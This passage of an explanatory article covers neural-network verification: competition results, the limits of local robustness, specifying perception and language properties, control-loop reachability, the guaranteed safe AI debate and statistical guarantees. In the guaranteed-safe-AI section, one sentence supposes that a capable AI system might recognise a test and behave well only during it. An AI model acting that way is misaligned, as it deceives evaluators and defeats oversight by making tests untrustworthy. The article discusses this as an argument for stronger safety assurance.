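| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
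| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT also took the first three places in a smaller second track. Agate's errors came partly from the bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

The most surprising entry is Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved only 56 fewer queries than the winner and had no recorded errors. AI can evidently now write a verifier that competes with tools specialists have developed for years.

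A zero in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a false UNSAT answer can go unnoticed. α,β-CROWN alone returned 1,982 accepted UNSAT answers. Some benchmarks have known answers, including one that translates 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic puzzles into networks. The organisers are considering using such answers to judge the tools directly, and they eventually want to require proof certificates.

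Neither change would make the tools practically sound. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA and nnenum among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, but its developers do not promise this for GPUs. A certificate can expose a mistake in a verifier's reasoning, but if it describes the network over real numbers, the engineer still has to account for rounding in the deployed network.

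## What a verified property leaves out

A network can satisfy its specification and still be useless, even if the proof covers rounding and the verifier has no bugs. For example, a classifier that answers "3" for every input is locally robust at every image and for every ε, because no change to an image alters its answer. Local robustness here means that nearby inputs get the same label the network gives the central image, a definition that *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues) attributes to most earlier work. Certified accuracy uses the correct label from the data instead, so the classifier fails on every image that is not a 3.

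Local robustness also covers only the surroundings of chosen images. For 28-by-28-pixel digits and ε = 0.1, each proof applies to a box at most 0.2 wide in each of 784 dimensions. The boxes around 10,000 test images together fill at most about 10^−544 of the space of possible images. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the figure exaggerates the problem, but nearly all the digits people will write in future also lie outside the boxes. Shifting a test image sideways by even one pixel usually moves it out of its box, because pixels along the edges of the digit change from dark to light.

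Researchers rely on local robustness partly because it avoids the harder task of characterising a set of images. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) observes that work on specifications had not addressed this task. Most researchers therefore proved properties that do not require it.

### When the correct label changes

Local robustness assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this assumption fails on handwritten digits at values of ε that researchers commonly use. For each digit, their program found the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled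 the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

| ε | Altered by | Successful changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

They tried these images on a network with a proof that its accuracy on test images was at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images altered by the program at ε = 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but the network kept the original label, as the proven property required, even when the correct label had changed.

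Adversarial training made these errors more common. Among successful changes at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while one trained with PGD at the same ε never did. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary ones.

Sometimes no choice of ε covers the harmless changes without also covering ones that alter the digit. Suppose a change of 0.3 turns a 3 into a 5, while a different change of 0.35 to the same 3 leaves it a 3. If ε is below 0.3, the property does not cover the harmless change, but if ε is 0.35, it requires the network to call the 5 a 3.

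A different distance measure would avoid the conflict if it always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels. But anyone with such a measure could build a perfect classifier by storing one example of each digit and giving every new image the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the right distance is as hard as the classification task.

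They also explain how a network can be too robust and still do well on test data. The number of bright pixels, for instance, should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8. In this dataset it predicts 8s fairly well, and a change of 0.4 per pixel does not remove the pattern. A network can use this pattern because the digits are clean and centred, and neither the training set nor the test set contains the altered images that would reveal the mistake. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

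### False alarms

The same specification can also make a verifier report a violation when the network's output is reasonable. For example, an allowed change may make a 0 that looks somewhat like a 6 look even more like one. If the network then classifies it as a 6, the verifier correctly reports a counterexample, but a person may see no error. Afzal and colleagues call this a false positive. It differs from a spurious counterexample because the network does produce the reported output.

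They measured how often this happens by running α,β-CROWN on three classifiers for digits and three for CIFAR-10, with about 1,000 images for each network and value of ε. Other networks, nine for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10, judged the labels in place of a human expert. A label counted as acceptable if about 30% of these networks chose it. By this test, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. The paper's headline rates, 6.9% and 1.95%, match only the first digit classifier and the first CIFAR-10 classifier.

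The researchers then checked the counterexamples for two of the networks by eye. They found 79 false positives among 695 digits, or 11.4%, although the paper states 12.86%. For CIFAR-10 they found 35 among 615, or 5.7%. The group of networks had missed more than half of the false positives among the digits, so it is a poor substitute for checking by eye.

Finally, they loosened the property so that the network could give any label the group accepted for the original image. For the digit classifier, the share of false positives fell to 3.2%, but the number of images for which the verifier could prove the property rose only from 294 to 307. So in most cases the verifier found another counterexample that violated the looser property too. Afzal and colleagues argue that the standard property can stop a verifier from approving a trustworthy network. Their results show this happens, but only for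 a small share of images. False positives matter more to an engineer who plans to retrain on the counterexamples, since some would teach the network a questionable label.

### Tasks that nobody can write as a formula

Collision avoidance and control are easier to specify because their inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. A cruise controller, for example, might have to keep a distance of at least 10 + 1.4v from the car ahead, where v is its own speed. No such formula defines which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a formula for a stop sign would have to capture every possible position, shape and orientation in terms of pixels.

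Specifying properties of language is no easier. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Verifiers can handle small text classifiers, but only by using numbers that represent the text. One set of queries in the 2025 competition represents each sentence by 30 numbers. A box around those numbers need not correspond to any set of sentences with the same meaning.

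*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) suggests specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving" is precise and does not mention the network that recognises objects. The paper considers an approximate specification, inferred from examples of the network's behaviour, good enough for testing the network itself. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) takes the whole-system approach, testing perception networks inside a simulated system against a requirement on that system.

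This approach needs a model of the surroundings. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour would leave nothing out, but would produce too many spurious violations to be useful. They propose working out which assumptions the proof needs and having the car monitor them as it drives.

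Another option is to define the concept with a second network, which *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* calls a specification network. An engineer could then try to prove that the car brakes whenever the specification network detects a stop sign. However, the proof does not cover signs that the specification network misses, and two networks trained on similar data may well miss the same signs.

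A simulator can also supply the set of inputs. Dreossi and colleagues describe work that defines robustness over descriptions of a scene, such as the positions of objects, which a renderer turns into images. In *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019), the property covers every image a simulator could generate, including those it has never produced. Each pedestrian's position is known from the simulator, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels.

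A generative network can replace the simulator, and the verifier can then treat the generator and the network under test as one larger network. Kaulen and colleagues describe two examples from the 2025 competition:

| Task | Inputs to the generator | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the distance to a vehicle ahead | The distance, and four numbers that vary the scene | The estimate is close to the distance used to generate the image |
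| Steer an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images | The aircraft's sideways position and heading, and two numbers that vary the scene | The steering command stays within a set range around a simpler formula |

When a generator produces the images, the verifier searches over the generator's four or five meaningful inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover snow or a dirty lens if the generator never produces them. The proof alone also cannot show how closely the generated images match real ones.

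### Proofs about a whole control loop

For a controller, what happens after many decisions matters most. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and bounds the network's commands for all of them. It then uses the equations of motion to find a region that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision, and repeats from that region. The property holds if no region contains an unsafe state. Each region is slightly too large, and these errors build up with every step.

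The yearly ARCH competition tests tools for this task. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that four tools attempted the same 12 problems in 2026 as the year before. The networks had at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. One tool, JuliaReach, had become much faster on several problems, but the tools could solve essentially the same problems as before.

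All four tools proved within about three seconds that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance when the car in front brakes. This proof covers five seconds of driving, and the starting speed of each car varies by less than 1%. Other problems were harder:

- For a drone that has to reach a set height and stay there, one tool needed 33 seconds and another 58 minutes. A third succeeded only when the range of starting states was a hundredth as wide in each direction.
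- For a pole balanced on a moving cart, one tool succeeded after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.
- No tool could verify a spacecraft docking controller, although simulations suggested that it was safe.

The verdict can also depend on assumptions about the rest of the system:

| System | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
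| Pendulum | The controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds | Requirement proved |
| Pendulum | The controller reacts continuously | Requirement violated |
| Aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second | The pilot follows each instruction with the middle permitted acceleration | No near-collision |
| Aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second | The pilot uses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together | Near-collision |

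Both rows for each system use the same network. The proof in the third row is correct, but it assumes a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, which real pilots might not do.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees to much more general AI systems. Their proposal combines a world model of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

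Some researchers argue that tests cannot provide enough assurance for very capable systems. Testers may miss a failure, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but after engineers developed better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

The most important objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Another critic's talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar point about biology, where scientists do not know what much of human DNA and RNA does.

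Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, this probability is 99% after 10,000 steps, or just under three hours. It falls to 37% after a million steps, or about 12 days. For a complex environment, ε probably also has to be estimated from observation and testing, which raises the same doubts about whether future conditions will resemble past ones.

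They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system needs a model good enough for its own plan, while a safety proof needs one that covers every way the system could cause harm, in a form that people can check. Their third reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

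People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. Seshia and colleagues warned that this kind of loose model would produce too many spurious violations. Whether a set broad enough to be realistic still permits a proof probably depends on the task.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, answered Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that scientists already know the physical laws behind everyday events, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify instead of verifying arbitrary ones. A commenter replied that a program's effects on other systems would still be hard to specify, since nobody knows how to state, for example, that a program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database. Omohundro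 then said that his main aim is to protect infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and computer hardware, against attacks by AI.

That narrower aim is much more realistic, and it helps settle some of the disagreement about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer can specify this with a list of forbidden sequences, whereas proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless would require the biological knowledge that the critics say is missing.

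Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. AI has reached that level since 2024, so the labour of writing proofs is a much weaker objection than it was. Dickson's objection concerns the model of the world, and a better prover does not correct errors in that model. AI may help with this as well, since language models can write and criticise candidate models and specifications, but people still have to compare the results with the world.

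*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research direction, but notes that sound world models are still hard to build and that a guarantee can cover only some modules of a system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose error they can measure and which a verifier can analyse. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. Nobody appears to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system yet.

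Max Tegmark, another co-author, nevertheless argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. Such a law would in effect ban artificial general intelligence if the critics are right about world models.

### Guarantees that hold with a probability

Statistical methods give weaker guarantees than a proof but stronger ones than a set of passed tests. They can handle larger networks, but each guarantee depends on where the randomness comes from.

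In randomised smoothing, the program adds the noise itself. Suppose the noise on each pixel has standard deviation σ, and the most common label appears on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The majority label then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean distance, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. If all of 1,000 sampled copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, R is then about 1.23. The guarantee requires no assumption about future images, but it is still a form of local robustness, so the correct label may change within R.

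Conformal prediction instead uses a sample of inputs. An engineer gives each one a score, such as the distance between the network's output and a reference value. With 999 inputs, the engineer takes the 990th smallest score as the limit. The score of a new input from the same source then exceeds this limit with probability at most 1%. The network can have any size or structure, so NNV offers a conformal method for networks that are too large for its exact analysis, as Kaulen and colleagues report.

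A 99% guarantee does not rule out a counterexample. If the output weight of the two-neuron network is 2.02, its output is 0 or less only when x is above about 0.995. A random x between −1 and 1 has about a 99.75% chance of satisfying the property, but x = 1 violates it. An attacker would choose x = 1, and the conformal guarantee does not apply to inputs chosen that way.

Ordinary testing can support a similar claim. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing help, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. The evidence is fairly weak, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the distance without a failure 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result applies only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues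 point out that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

| Method | What it guarantees | Source of the uncertainty | Assumption about future inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof by a sound verifier | No violation anywhere in the specified set | None | They lie in the set |
| Randomised smoothing | The same majority label within R of one input | Sampled noise | They lie within R of that input |
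| Conformal prediction | A new input stays within the limit with a chosen probability | Sampled inputs | They come from the same source as the sample |
| Testing without failures | The failure rate is below a limit, with a chosen confidence | Sampled inputs | They come from the same source as the tests |
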